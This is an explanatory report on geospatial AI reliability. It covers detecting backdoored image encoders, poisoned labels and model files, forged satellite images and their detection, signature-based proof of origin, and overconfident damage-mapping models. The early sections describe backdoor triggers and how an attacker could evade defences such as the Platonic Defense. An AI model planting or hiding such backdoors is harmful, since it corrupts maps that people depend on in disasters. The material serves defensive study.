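The exception is CLIP-Inspector, which shows that a search designed for one type of encoder can work where general searches fail. All five models in its test had a backdoor, so the test gives no false-alarm rate, and the tool doesn't help with other types of encoder. It would be sensible for developers of the most widely used geospatial encoders to build a similar tool for them.

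Two other defences from 2026 need neither the training data nor any labels. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each image as it arrives. It divides the image into 256 patches, covers them one by one in random order, and computes an embedding at each step. The embedding of an ordinary image drifts gradually as patches are covered. If the image contains a trigger, the embedding hardly moves at first, because the encoder's attention is almost entirely on the trigger, and then jumps once enough of the trigger is covered. The software clusters the embeddings and flags the image if they form more than one cluster.

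Against five backdoored encoders, BackdoorIDS found 83% to 97% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 17% to 28% of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues added triggers to 5% of their test images, far more than an agency would expect to see. If only 10 tiles in 10,000 contained a trigger, a detector with a 25% false-alarm rate would flag about 2,500 clean tiles along with up to 10 triggered ones. Huang and colleagues report that a stricter setting brings false alarms close to zero and still detects more triggered images than older methods.

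The check takes an acceptable amount of time. It took about 0.2 seconds per image with a CLIP encoder, so a full Sentinel-2 scene of about 2,400 tiles would take about 8 minutes.

The four test sets contain house numbers, traffic signs and everyday photographs, but no satellite images. Satellite images might cause more false alarms, because many show one small object on a plain background. If a patch covers the only ship on an empty sea, the embedding may change sharply, just as it does when a patch covers a trigger.

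*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder with several trusted ones. The method relies on the observation that independently trained large encoders tend to agree on which images resemble each other. A small network learns from clean images to predict the suspect encoder's embedding from those of the trusted encoders. If an image's actual embedding doesn't match the prediction, the software flags the image, and a second version of the network can move the embedding back towards one consistent with the trusted encoders.

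Chen and colleagues prove that the average gap between matching and mismatched embeddings is at least as large as the information that the suspect encoder shares with the trusted ones. The proof assumes that the mismatches are random, as if the embedding came from a different picture, but an attacker wouldn't choose them at random. The trusted encoders are public models such as DINOv2 and CLIP, so an attacker could look for a trigger that moves their embeddings in the same direction. Fu's team moved the embeddings of five CLIP models at once when they attacked vision-language models.

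The main comparison covers more than ten attacks on ImageNet photographs, and Chen and colleagues included no satellite encoder among the model families they examined for agreement. An agency could build a satellite version, since dozens of geospatial encoders exist, but these often take different bands and pixel sizes. Prithvi, for example, takes six bands at 30 metres, while CLIP takes only red, green and blue.

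### Where the data and the models come from

The raw images are probably the safest part of the supply chain when they come from public agencies' archives, as Prithvi's did. Encoders trained on web images are more exposed. Huang and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others that found it practical to poison web-scale datasets.

Labels are easier to falsify. A developer who needs the outlines of buildings or roads can take them from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers draw and anyone with an account can edit. Other volunteers may correct a false edit, but the developer will still get it if they download a copy before the correction.

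Smaller groups of helpers are easier to supervise. Brewer had earlier gathered road labels through a phone app that measured how much a car shook. Thirty trained people drove 2,400 kilometres of Virginia roads with it, and the thresholds between good, medium and poor roads were based on their impressions of the ride. Only 712 of the 53,686 road images showed poor roads. An attacker who relabelled 36 of those would poison less than 0.1% of the dataset, but 5% of the class that a road agency cares about most. Developers should therefore consider what poisoning rate they could tolerate in each class, especially the rare ones.

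Developers mostly share finished encoders through model hubs, websites where they upload weights for others to download. NASA and IBM uploaded the first Prithvi model to one of these hubs, Hugging Face, in 2023. Individuals can upload models there too. Jin and colleagues, like many researchers, took one of their starting networks from an individual's page.

An agency can detect a swapped file by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the one the original developers publish. If the codes match, the file is the one they released. A match doesn't rule out a backdoor in the developers' own version, including one inherited from someone else's encoder that they didn't check.

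The review of 89 geospatial foundation models gives some idea of how well developers support such checks. Two raters scored each model on seven aspects of usability, including scientific permanence, which is whether work that relies on the model will remain reproducible. Young and colleagues found that most developers share their code but almost none provide archival permanence, meaning a copy that will still be available and unchanged years later. Without one, an agency may be unable to show which version of an encoder produced a disputed map, so it should keep its own copy of the file together with the checksum.

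They also found that documentation rarely addresses where a model's training data came from, and that nearly a third of the models offer users no support beyond the source code. Their trust and transparency category covers features that help users judge an output, such as a display of uncertainty. None of the seven categories covers security, so a model could get the top score in every category and still contain a backdoor.

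Users of precomputed embeddings such as AlphaEarth's can't search for backdoors, because Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning need the weights and BackdoorIDS needs the image. But an attacker would have to get the trigger into the images that Google processes. Google takes these from the satellite operators, so the trigger would probably have to be on the ground and, at 10 metres per pixel, very large. An error by the maker or a swapped download is a more realistic worry for these users than a backdoor.

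### Has it happened?

Researchers planted all the satellite backdoors described above in their own models, and none of their papers reports a backdoor in a geospatial model that someone had released for others to use. This is only weak evidence that no such backdoors exist, since users rarely look for them and most of the available tools would have missed Poison-then-Hide. Jin and colleagues have published the code for their attack but have not released any of the backdoored encoders.

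## Forged satellite images and proof of origin

Forged satellite images have circulated for years, whereas nobody has reported a backdoored geospatial model in public use. Forged images cause errors even in a sound model, so hardening the model or searching it for backdoors does not help.

### How forgers make an overhead image

A forger can generate a whole scene or edit a real one. Bo Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the first method in 2021, in a study they called "deep fake geography". According to *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022), Zhao's team trained a CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one style into another, on street maps paired with Google Earth images of the same places. They used 1,196 pairs for Seattle and 1,122 for Beijing. Given a street map of Tacoma, a city near Seattle, the network produced an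 image with Tacoma's street plan and the landscape of Seattle or Beijing.

Editing is more common in the documented cases. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, a collection of forgeries from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, use three main techniques. In copy-move, the forger pastes part of an image elsewhere in the same image. In splicing, the pasted part comes from a different image. In inpainting, a diffusion model fills a marked area with new content. Software then hides the seam by blending:

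edited image = α × pasted content + (1 − α) × original image

The value α is 1 inside the pasted area and 0 well outside it, and it changes gradually at the edge. Where α is 0.5, pasting a roof with brightness 200 onto a field with brightness 100 gives a brightness of 150.

In 2022, the limits of image generators made it hard to fake a complete satellite product. According to the overview, they produced at most 512 by 512 pixels at a time, usually with 8 bits per value instead of the 10 to 16 bits of many satellite products, and left out the metadata. A Sentinel-2 scene is 10,980 pixels wide, so a forger would have needed nearly 500 patches of that size for a single 10-metre band. These limits matter much less to someone who edits only a small area of a genuine file. Radar images can be altered too, because ordinary photo software can edit the brightness images that Sentinel-1 users download.

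### Where a forgery can enter a decision

Forged satellite images can most easily influence public decisions through public reports. In the first hours of a flood, a civil protection office may trust a fake image on social media and send boats to a dry village. Open-source analysts, who work from published images, can also pass on a fake, and their findings reach newspapers and ministries. A developer who collects images from the web may train a damage model on invented damage, a form of data poisoning.

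Forgers have as much difficulty reaching the product feed as people planting adversarial pixels do, although a forger can also pose as a supplier. Most of the documented fakes below took the first two routes.

### The Google Earth image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to the web version of Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place and describe what they wanted to see. Malwarebytes' *Online backlash ends in Google rolling back Google Earth AI tool* (2026) notes that the tool had an advantage over an ordinary generator because it started from the real satellite image, so the surrounding buildings and landscape were accurate.

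Critics tried Google's AI satellite image tool within hours of its release. Brumfiel reports in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) that the open-source researcher Henk van Ess asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and that "nothing was refused". The American broadcaster NPR made images of a flooded US Capitol and of fires on Kharg Island, the site of a large Iranian oil terminal. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda made an image showing a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

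Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, saying it would work on stronger safeguards. It also defended the design, noting that every picture carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's own tools can detect, and that the pictures never appeared in Google Earth for other users, as Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports.

The second point is correct and important, because nobody's reference imagery changed, but a forger only needs a screenshot. Korda says researchers quickly disproved Google's claim that people could check any doubtful picture for the watermark. Korda also says few viewers would try. The watermark has worked at least once, on a fake from the Iran war described below. A picture without the watermark could still come from another company's generator.

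### Fakes from the Iran war

In March 2026 the Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" images of what it called an American radar in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced them to a US naval base in Bahrain. The first was a genuine Google Earth image from February 2025. The second was an AI-altered version of it in which the vehicles stood in exactly the same places and some buildings had changed shape. The post had over 950,000 views.

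Iran had attacked that base, and satellite images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed real damage. A damage model given the forgery could therefore have correctly reported that the base was hit while marking the wrong buildings. Such an output would lack integrity even though its main finding was true.

In another case, an account on X used the name and stolen logos of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-analysis company that doesn't use X, to post pictures of burning oil installations in Qatar. The layout of the tanks was real, but the plumes of smoke were nearly identical to each other. A third fake supposedly showed that Israeli and US jets had bombed an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground. In *Fake AI satellite images fuel US-Iran war disinformation*, published on Newswav, the news agency AFP reports finding gibberish coordinates and a SynthID watermark in the picture.

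These cases came to light because the forgers were careless, so they are weak evidence of how many better fakes went unnoticed. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* cites a New York Times count of more than 110 AI-generated fakes in the war's first two weeks, but that count covers images and videos of every kind, not only satellite images.

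Fakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat expects governments to call real satellite images fake more often. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that every side in a war can benefit from such doubt. An agency may therefore have to prove that its own images are genuine.

### Maps that the publisher altered

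On 17 August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex, Russia's main map service, had covered a missile site near Kronstadt with copied pieces of forest. Yandex had usually blurred such places until then, according to Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026). The military expert Marko Eklund told Yle that the edit made no operational sense, because Western and Ukrainian forces have their own imagery.

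Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes repeated trees and visible seams in an edited image. Other providers' images show buildings and paved areas where the false forest appears. In 2022, Strick had found similar copied trees over a military area in Seoul on the Korean service Naver. He also recalls a 2013 case in which Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an image he had bought of Volkel Air Base, in the Netherlands, showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area.

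In the Yandex and Volkel cases, the images were altered on the supply side, so a customer who received the file exactly as the supplier sent it would still have had a false picture.

### How well detectors work

Zhao's team also built a detector for the fakes it had made, using 26 measurements of an image's colour, texture and periodic patterns. *Deep Fake Geography* (Zhao, 2022), a set of lecture slides, reports that the detector identified CycleGAN fakes effectively. Later detectors use neural networks, and many score very well when the test fakes come from the same generators as the training fakes.

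*Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) combined two older collections of fakes, made with StyleGAN2 and CycleGAN, and kept 5% of the images for the final test. A vision transformer classified 95.11% of them correctly and a ResNet-50 87.02%. The ResNet-50 sometimes mistook genuine deserts and cloudy stretches of ocean for fakes, which would be a problem in flood mapping. Since the test images came from the same collections as the training images, the figures don't measure how well either network would detect fakes from a newer generator.

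In *RSFAKE-1M*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 500,000 real images and made 500,000 fakes with ten diffusion models. They tested eight existing detectors on these images, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 61%, when guessing would give 50%. One of the eight had scored 100% on the collection it was trained on.

A separate ResNet-50 detector was then trained on the fakes from each of the ten diffusion models. The detector trained on one version of the GeoSynth generator was almost perfect on that version and a close relative, but scored only 50% to 54% on the other eight models. The best detector, trained on inpainted images, scored at least 97% on seven of the other nine models and 57% on the worst.

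Arndt and colleagues designed their test to separate the difficulty of handling new generators from that of handling new sources of real images. Their detection set has 8,500 real images from several satellite and aerial collections and 7,500 fakes. They trained five detectors on one part of the set and tested them on three others.

| Detector | Accuracy, familiar generators and image sources | Accuracy, new generators | Accuracy, new generators and new image sources |
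|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3 with a one-layer head | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

The overall figures combine missed fakes with false alarms on real images. In the last test, the DINOv3 detector missed 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the real images. AIDE missed 21% and flagged 18%. Co-Spy flagged 46% of the real images. An agency that bought 1,000 genuine images from an operator whose images the detector had not been trained on would have to clear about 70 false alarms with the DINOv3 detector and 180 with AIDE.

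Finding the edited part of an image is even harder. TruFor, a network that marks suspicious pixels, reached an F-score of 0.80 on forgeries like those in its training set, but 0.27 when it was trained on a different collection. Objects copied within one image were among the hardest to find, perhaps because the copied pixels come from the same sensor as their surroundings. Arndt and colleagues acknowledge that they used one model for all their inpainting and did not test pixel marking on unfamiliar kinds of edit.

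A detector is useful for sorting pictures from social media, where most have no known origin, and a person should review any picture it flags. A pass from a detector is weak evidence that an image is genuine, and it gets weaker with each new image generator.

### Proof of origin, step by step

Proof of origin avoids the contest with new generators, because the operator vouches for its genuine files and nobody has to recognise the fakes.

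Proof of origin starts with a hash, a checksum like the one that reveals a swapped encoder file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for any file. If someone changes one pixel by one brightness level, the new hash looks entirely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But if the hash is on the same website as the file, an intruder can replace both.

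A digital signature solves that problem. The operator has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes:

signature = sign( hash of the file, private key )

The office computes the hash of its own copy and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. It has to get the public key by a separate route, such as a contract or a certificate from an authority it trusts. Otherwise, an impostor like the false MizarVision account could sign its forgeries with its own key.

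The third part is a log of processing steps, needed because even legitimate processing changes the file so that the signature no longer matches. When the office corrects a Level-1C image for haze and cuts it into tiles, each tile is a new file with a new hash. Whoever does a step signs a log entry that records the input and output hashes, the operation, the software version and the time. An auditor can follow the entries from the final map back to the operator's file and repeat any step. Rounding can differ between computers, so the auditor may have to compare pixel values instead of hashes.

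C2PA, an open standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google, packages these parts for pictures and video. Its Content Credentials are a signed record of a file's origin and edits, usually stored inside the file. A screenshot does not include the record, and many websites strip it out. C2PA also suits a single picture better than a Sentinel-2 product, which is a folder with separate files for the bands and the metadata.

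The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem, the European Union's download portal for Sentinel data, runs a traceability service that stores signed records separately from the products. A user can look up a product and compare its recorded hash with the hash of the downloaded copy. An agency that buys commercial images can ask in its contract for the same kind of record, with a signed hash for every delivered file.

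### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the file is the one the key's holder issued, provided nobody has stolen the key. Signatures would have stopped only some of the cases above.

| Case | Result of a signature check | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-altered "after" picture | Fails: no operator signed it | – |
| Pixels changed between operator and encoder | Fails: the hash differs | – |
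| Forest that the publisher itself pasted over a site | Passes | An image from another operator |
| A genuine old image with a new caption | Passes | Reading the date in the signed metadata |
| A decoy or painted silhouette on the ground | Passes | Radar, or a visit |
| A genuine image that the model misreads | Passes | An independent ground sample |

The date is the easiest of these to overlook. An image's signature can still be valid when the image is years old. The office should automatically check the acquisition time and reject images older than the decision allows. This works only if the operator's signature covers the acquisition time.

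Agencies also need a rule for unsigned images. Most genuine images have no signature, so a missing signature doesn't prove forgery. An agency could bar unsigned images from automatic decisions but let staff use them as leads. After a flood, this rule would slow the use of volunteers' drone images, which may be the only ones taken below the clouds.

Comparing images from two operators can reveal changes that a signature misses, because an operator can alter its own image and still sign it. Both operators must have photographed the place at about the same time and be willing to release the images. During the Iran war, many commercial providers restricted public access to their sharpest images to keep them from being used for targeting, and outside analysts lost much of the material they needed for such comparisons.

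## Damage mapping after disasters: unfamiliar scenes and overconfident models

A genuine satellite image with a valid signature can still lead to a wrong damage map, even if nobody has tampered with the model. Every disaster produces scenes unlike those in the model's training data, and models often assign high confidence to wrong predictions about such scenes.

### How analysts and models grade damage

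In the first hours after an earthquake or hurricane, relief organisations must decide where to send search teams, how much shelter to prepare and how to route aid. They need to know which neighbourhoods suffered most, and a satellite can photograph a whole city in one pass.

People still draw most of the official damage maps. The Copernicus Emergency Management Service, the European Union's disaster mapping service, orders new satellite images of the affected area and publishes damage maps within hours. Its experts mostly work by eye, which is slow, costly and hard to scale up when several disasters happen at once (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*). UNOSAT, the United Nations' satellite mapping service, also relies on expert interpretation.

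Analysts and models usually compare an image from before the disaster with one from after it. The earlier image shows where the buildings stood, but it may be years old. It won't show houses built since then, and a house demolished before the disaster can look like one the disaster destroyed. Cioppa and colleagues therefore argue that a system should rely mainly on the later image and treat the earlier one as a bonus.

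xBD, the most widely used dataset, has four damage grades. Copernicus analysts mark buildings as destroyed, damaged or possibly damaged. The last grade reflects the analyst's doubt more than the building's condition. In BRIGHT, a dataset that combines optical and radar images, possibly damaged buildings count as intact, so a model trained on it learns to classify them as undamaged.

| xBD grade | What the annotators looked for |
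|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of water, burning or structural harm |
| Minor damage | Partial burning, missing pieces of roof, cracks, water around the building or a volcanic flow close by |
| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof has collapsed, a volcanic flow is reaching the building, or water or mud surrounds it |
| Destroyed | The building has collapsed, burned out, gone under water or mud, or vanished |

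The criteria for both minor and major damage include water around the building, so two careful annotators could grade the same flooded house differently. Satellite images taken from almost directly overhead also can't show a cracked façade or a collapsed floor under an intact roof.

### The xBD benchmark and unseen disasters

xBD contains outlines and grades for 850,736 buildings from 19 disasters between 2011 and 2019, with satellite images from before and after each one. About three quarters of the buildings have no damage. A model that calls every building undamaged is therefore about 75% accurate and completely useless. To avoid rewarding such models, the competition built on xBD used this score:

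overall score = 0.3 × F-score for finding buildings + 0.7 × harmonic mean of the F-scores for the four grades

A harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of its values, so a model can't score well if it ignores a rare grade. The dataset's original baseline model reached an overall F-score of 0.27, while the best model in the review by Cioppa and colleagues reached 0.82.

That progress may overstate how well the models would perform in a new disaster. The dataset's documentation doesn't make clear whether the same region can appear in both the training and the test images. If it can, a model may score well on the test partly because it has already learned what the roofs in that town look like.

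BRIGHT allows a stricter test, in which models map damage from a disaster without any labelled examples from it. The usual measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the area that either covers, then averages the results across classes. Models scored less than 40% on unseen disasters, compared with about 50% when they could learn from labels from the same disaster. The most robust model, ChangeMamba, scored 39.4% with no labels from the new disaster and 43.2% in a test with one labelled example per class. Such labels are rarely available in the first hours after a disaster.

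### Maps from real disasters

Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab avoids the problem of unseen disasters by training a new model for each one. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz et al., 2026) describes the lab's platform, which, together with its predecessors, has supported the response to 31 disasters since early 2023. The maps went to the American Red Cross, the World Food Programme and the UN's humanitarian coordination office, among others.

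The platform offers two methods. In the first, the analyst outlines some intact and some damaged buildings on the new image, and the software trains a network on that scene alone. The network labels every pixel, and the software calculates the damaged share of each building's known outline. A round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours. In the second, a pretrained encoder produces an embedding for every building. The analyst labels a few buildings by clicking on them, and a small head running in the web browser rescores the rest within seconds.

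Robinson and colleagues tested the embedding method on xBD. With 1% of a disaster's labels (a few dozen buildings), the best encoders reached an AUC of 0.84. A conventionally trained network reached 0.77 with 1% of the labels and 0.88 with all of them.

The next table shows how the lab's maps performed in real responses. Recall is the share of damaged buildings that the map flags, and precision is the share of flagged buildings that are damaged.

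| Response | Recall | Precision | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork, Mississippi, March 2023 | 80% | 86% | Field survey |
| Wildfire, Lahaina, Hawaii, August 2023 | 99% | 96% | Expert reading of images |
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River, Jamaica, October 2025 | 96% | 82% | Expert reading of images |
| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay, Jamaica, October 2025 | 86% | 71% | Expert reading of images |
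| Hurricane Melissa, St. Elizabeth, Jamaica, October 2025 | 76% | 91% | Expert reading of images |
| Cyclone Gezani, Toamasina, Madagascar, February 2026 | 97% | 79% | Expert reading of images |

Only the Rolling Fork map was checked against what people found on the ground. In the other cases, an expert looked at the same kind of image as the model. If a building collapsed inside but kept its roof, both would classify it as intact, and the model would be scored as correct. The recall figures therefore probably overstate how much of the real damage the models found.

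In an independent study, Anu Ramachandran and two colleagues compared one of the lab's maps, of the 2023 Turkey earthquake, with the actual condition of health facilities. Robinson and colleagues report that the map flagged 43% of the damaged facilities and correctly left 94% of the undamaged ones unflagged. It missed damaged facilities partly because the software doesn't attribute rubble outside a building's outline to that building. When the researchers combined the predictions over a wider area around each facility, the map flagged 71% of the damaged ones but produced more false alarms.

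In Jamaica, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 known buildings around Black River, leaving 45,000 visible. The lab estimated that 31,000 of the area's buildings larger than 50 square metres, or 62%, were damaged. That implies a total of about 50,000 buildings, so the estimate seems to include some that were hidden and to assume that they were damaged at the same rate as the visible ones.

In June 2026 the lab mapped the Venezuelan coast after an earthquake and flagged 8,400 of about 69,000 visible buildings. Robinson and colleagues report no recall or precision for that map. They describe all their maps as aids for setting priorities, not substitutes for field checks.

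### What a missed building and a false alarm cost

If the Turkey figures held for a region with 1,000 health facilities, 200 of them damaged, the map would flag 86 of the damaged facilities, miss the other 114, and wrongly flag 48 undamaged ones. About one in eight of the 866 unflagged facilities would be damaged. An official who assumed that an unflagged hospital was working could send ambulances to a damaged one.

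During a search for survivors, a missed building may mean that nobody looks for the people inside, while a false alarm wastes a team's time and delays the search of another building. Robinson and colleagues do not assign a weight to either error, but a planner has to. If missing one collapsed building is as bad as 20 wasted visits, a team should go wherever the probability of collapse is above about 5%.

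That rule works only if the probabilities are realistic. If a model gives each building in a group a 2% probability of collapse, but 15% of them have collapsed, the rule would skip the whole group.

The consequences of errors change when officials use the map for other purposes. If it determines who gets repair money, a false alarm sends money to the owner of an undamaged house, and a miss means a family has to appeal. If officials only need a total, to decide how many tents to order, the two errors partly cancel out. At the rates measured in Montego Bay, for every 100 damaged buildings a map would find 86 and add 35 false alarms, giving a raw count of 121. HASTE uses the expert-checked sample to correct the total, but this doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

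### Every disaster brings a new place, sensor and sky

Distribution shift, the gap between a model's training data and the data it is used on, is hard to avoid in damage mapping because the place is nearly always new to the model. A model trained on timber houses in Florida may not recognise a collapsed concrete block in Turkey. The sensor also changes because agencies use whatever images they can get. The lab's maps of Jamaica used satellite images for two areas and aircraft images for two others, and its map of Venezuela combined five scenes from three companies. Images may also contain smoke or broken cloud, which developers often filter out of training data.

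*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026), a public test of how models cope with real shifts of this kind, pairs familiar and unfamiliar datasets for 11 tasks. The unfamiliar data comes from other regions, periods, sensors or sources. Eight geospatial foundation models performed about 20% worse on this data, whatever their size, design or training method. The foundation models were about as robust as general vision models and models trained from scratch on labelled images, so an agency can't assume that pretraining on satellite images will prevent this drop in a new region.

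*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) instead isolates the effect of the sensor and the sky by applying 12 disturbances, including haze, blur, missing strips and small rotations, to high-resolution optical images. Unlike the deliberate attacks on change detection, these disturbances are not designed to mislead a model.

On disturbed images of the AID scenes, models pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images, as Prithvi was, lost an average of 12 to 29 percentage points of accuracy. Models that had learned to match images with text lost 5 to 8 points. Motion blur was the most harmful disturbance for 15 of the 16 models. But when labeling every pixel in aerial images of the German city of Potsdam, every model lost less than 6 points to motion blur, and the models pretrained by filling in hidden parts were generally more accurate, even on disturbed images. An agency therefore has to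 test models on its own task, since results from another task may lead it to choose the wrong one.

Some recent systems transfer to new disasters better than others. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, which finds each building and road, predicts its condition, and then uses an explicit program to count those that match a question. On 15 disasters, SIREN made smaller counting errors than four satellite-image models and two general commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

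The team then used SIREN on Hurricane Ian in 2022 and the Eaton and Palisades fires in 2025, without training it on these events, and checked the results against independent damage records for individual buildings. SIREN's error in counting destroyed buildings was 44%, 36% and 8% lower, respectively, than that of the best of the four satellite-image models.

These are relative improvements, so they don't show how close SIREN came to the true counts. A count can also be right by accident, since one missed building and one false alarm in the same scene cancel out. Users can at least inspect which buildings the program selected. Gupta and colleagues say the estimates should support expert assessment, not replace it.

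### Calibration

A model that performs badly on unfamiliar scenes would do less harm if it gave low confidence to its wrong answers. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model labels tiles with 80% confidence, 80% of those labels are correct.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The software sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

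ECE = sum over all groups of ( share of predictions in the group × |accuracy − average confidence| )

Suppose a flood model labels 100 tiles. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95 and gets 70% of those right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.60 and gets 55% right. The gaps are 0.25 and 0.05, so the error is:

0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17

The model is overconfident in both groups, but nearly all of the error comes from the tiles it seems surest about.

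Under an abstention rule, a model passes cases to a person when its confidence is low. If the flood office has a person check every tile with a confidence below 0.9, that person reviews 40 tiles and can correct 18 mistakes. The other 60 tiles go straight onto the map with another 18 mistakes, so the review catches only half of the errors.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. The flood model is right on 64 of the 100 tiles. If it gave every tile a confidence of 0.64, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence would no longer help anyone decide which tiles to check.

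### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues published the first systematic study of how well geospatial foundation models are calibrated when conditions change. They compared 16 frozen encoders on nine datasets, four for classifying scenes and five for labelling pixels. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one used untrained random filters.

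For classification, the team gave every encoder the same kind of simple head, trained on clean images. They then added cloud and shadow, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at the lowest level and all of them at the highest.

| Test images | ECE, Earth-observation encoders | ECE, general encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, all four classification datasets | 0.034 | 0.038 |
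| Cloud, level 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur, level 3 of 5 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Clean, the two datasets with only red, green and blue | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Cloud, level 3 of 5, the same two datasets | 0.44 | 0.25 |

On clean images, the two groups were also almost equally accurate, at 85% and 84%. In the last two rows, the encoders used identical bands, while on the other datasets each used whichever set of bands gave it the highest accuracy. The gap under cloud was slightly larger with identical bands, so the choice of bands doesn't explain it.

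Average accuracy across all 16 encoders also fell, from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud level 3 and 15% at level 5. The models' failure was that they kept giving confident answers, since nobody could expect a model to classify a scene that cloud covers completely.

Calibration under cloud varied widely between encoders. At cloud level 3, the ECE was 0.59 for a version of Prithvi and 0.09 for Swin-Tiny, a network trained on photographs. The rank correlation between encoders' calibration on clean and on cloudy images was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For accuracy, it was 0.39. An agency that picks the best-calibrated encoder on a standard benchmark therefore learns almost nothing about which one will be best calibrated under cloud.

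The pixel-labelling tests used only noise and blur, because one of the datasets already labelled real clouds. The results were similar. The ECE grew by a factor of 4.8 for Earth-observation encoders and 3.5 for general ones between clean images and the strongest blur.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the Earth-observation encoders are too rigid. When cloud or noise changed an image, the overall arrangement of these encoders' embeddings changed much less than that of the general encoders' embeddings. The head then receives numbers much like those from clean images and gives a similar confidence, although the information needed for the prediction is gone. The evidence is only correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, doesn't fit the explanation because its embeddings were rigid but it was the least overconfident of the 16.

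Filtering cloudy images out of pretraining data, as Prithvi's developers did, can't fully explain the gap, because the gap also appeared with noise and blur. Training on photographs often includes deliberately blurring them and changing their colours, which may teach general encoders to handle such disturbances. The two groups also differed in size and design, and the study couldn't separate these effects.

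The disturbances were artificial, the encoders stayed frozen, and none of the nine datasets shows disaster damage. The exact figures therefore don't apply to damage maps. But people commonly use these models with a frozen encoder and a small head, which is close to HASTE's faster method.

Developers rarely look for this problem. None of the 152 model papers that Lehmann and colleagues searched reports a measure of calibration in this sense. Where the word "calibration" appears, it refers to adjusting the satellite's sensor. REOBench and EarthShift don't measure model calibration either.

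### When abstention fails

Lehmann and colleagues also tested abstention by dropping the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measuring how much the accuracy of the rest improved. The improvement shrank towards zero as the disturbances grew stronger, and for a few encoders accuracy fell slightly. Many of the wrong predictions had high confidence, so this rule did not remove them.

Cloud is the easiest case to handle without relying on the model's confidence, because software can detect it separately. HASTE marks buildings under cloud as unknown, whatever the damage model would have predicted. Noise and thin haze are harder, because much of the image remains visible and a cloud detector may miss them.

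### Correcting the confidence

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides a head's raw scores for all the labels by one number, T, before the head converts them into probabilities. A T greater than 1 lowers the confidence. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples.

If the flood model has only two labels, flooded and dry, a T of 3.5 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.70 and one of 0.60 to 0.53. This reduces the ECE on the 100 tiles from 0.17 to about 0.01, but it doesn't correct any labels. With two labels, it also doesn't change which tiles have the lowest confidence, so if the office checks the 40 least certain tiles, it checks the same 40 as before.

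The fitted T is also right only for images like those used to choose it. Lehmann and colleagues chose T on 400 clean images, because an agency wouldn't have labelled images from the next disaster. At cloud level 3, the average ECE of the Earth-observation encoders was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained models, which are expected to disagree on difficult cases. With five heads on each encoder, the expected calibration error (ECE) at cloud level 3 fell for most encoders but stayed high. With the Prithvi encoder, it fell by 0.026 at level 3 but rose by 0.027 at level 5. The five heads all use the same embedding, so they may all make the same mistake if the encoder has lost the information about an image.

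The team also tried a Gaussian-process head, which uses many functions that fit the training data rather than just one. It made an agency's confidence scores more reliable under heavy cloud, where it roughly halved the ECE, but less reliable on clean images, where the ECE tripled from 0.036 to 0.108.

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible damage grades instead of one grade with a confidence. For each of 99 labelled buildings, the software records a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct grade. It takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new building, it lists every grade whose score is at or below the threshold. One building might get only "destroyed" and another "minor or major damage".

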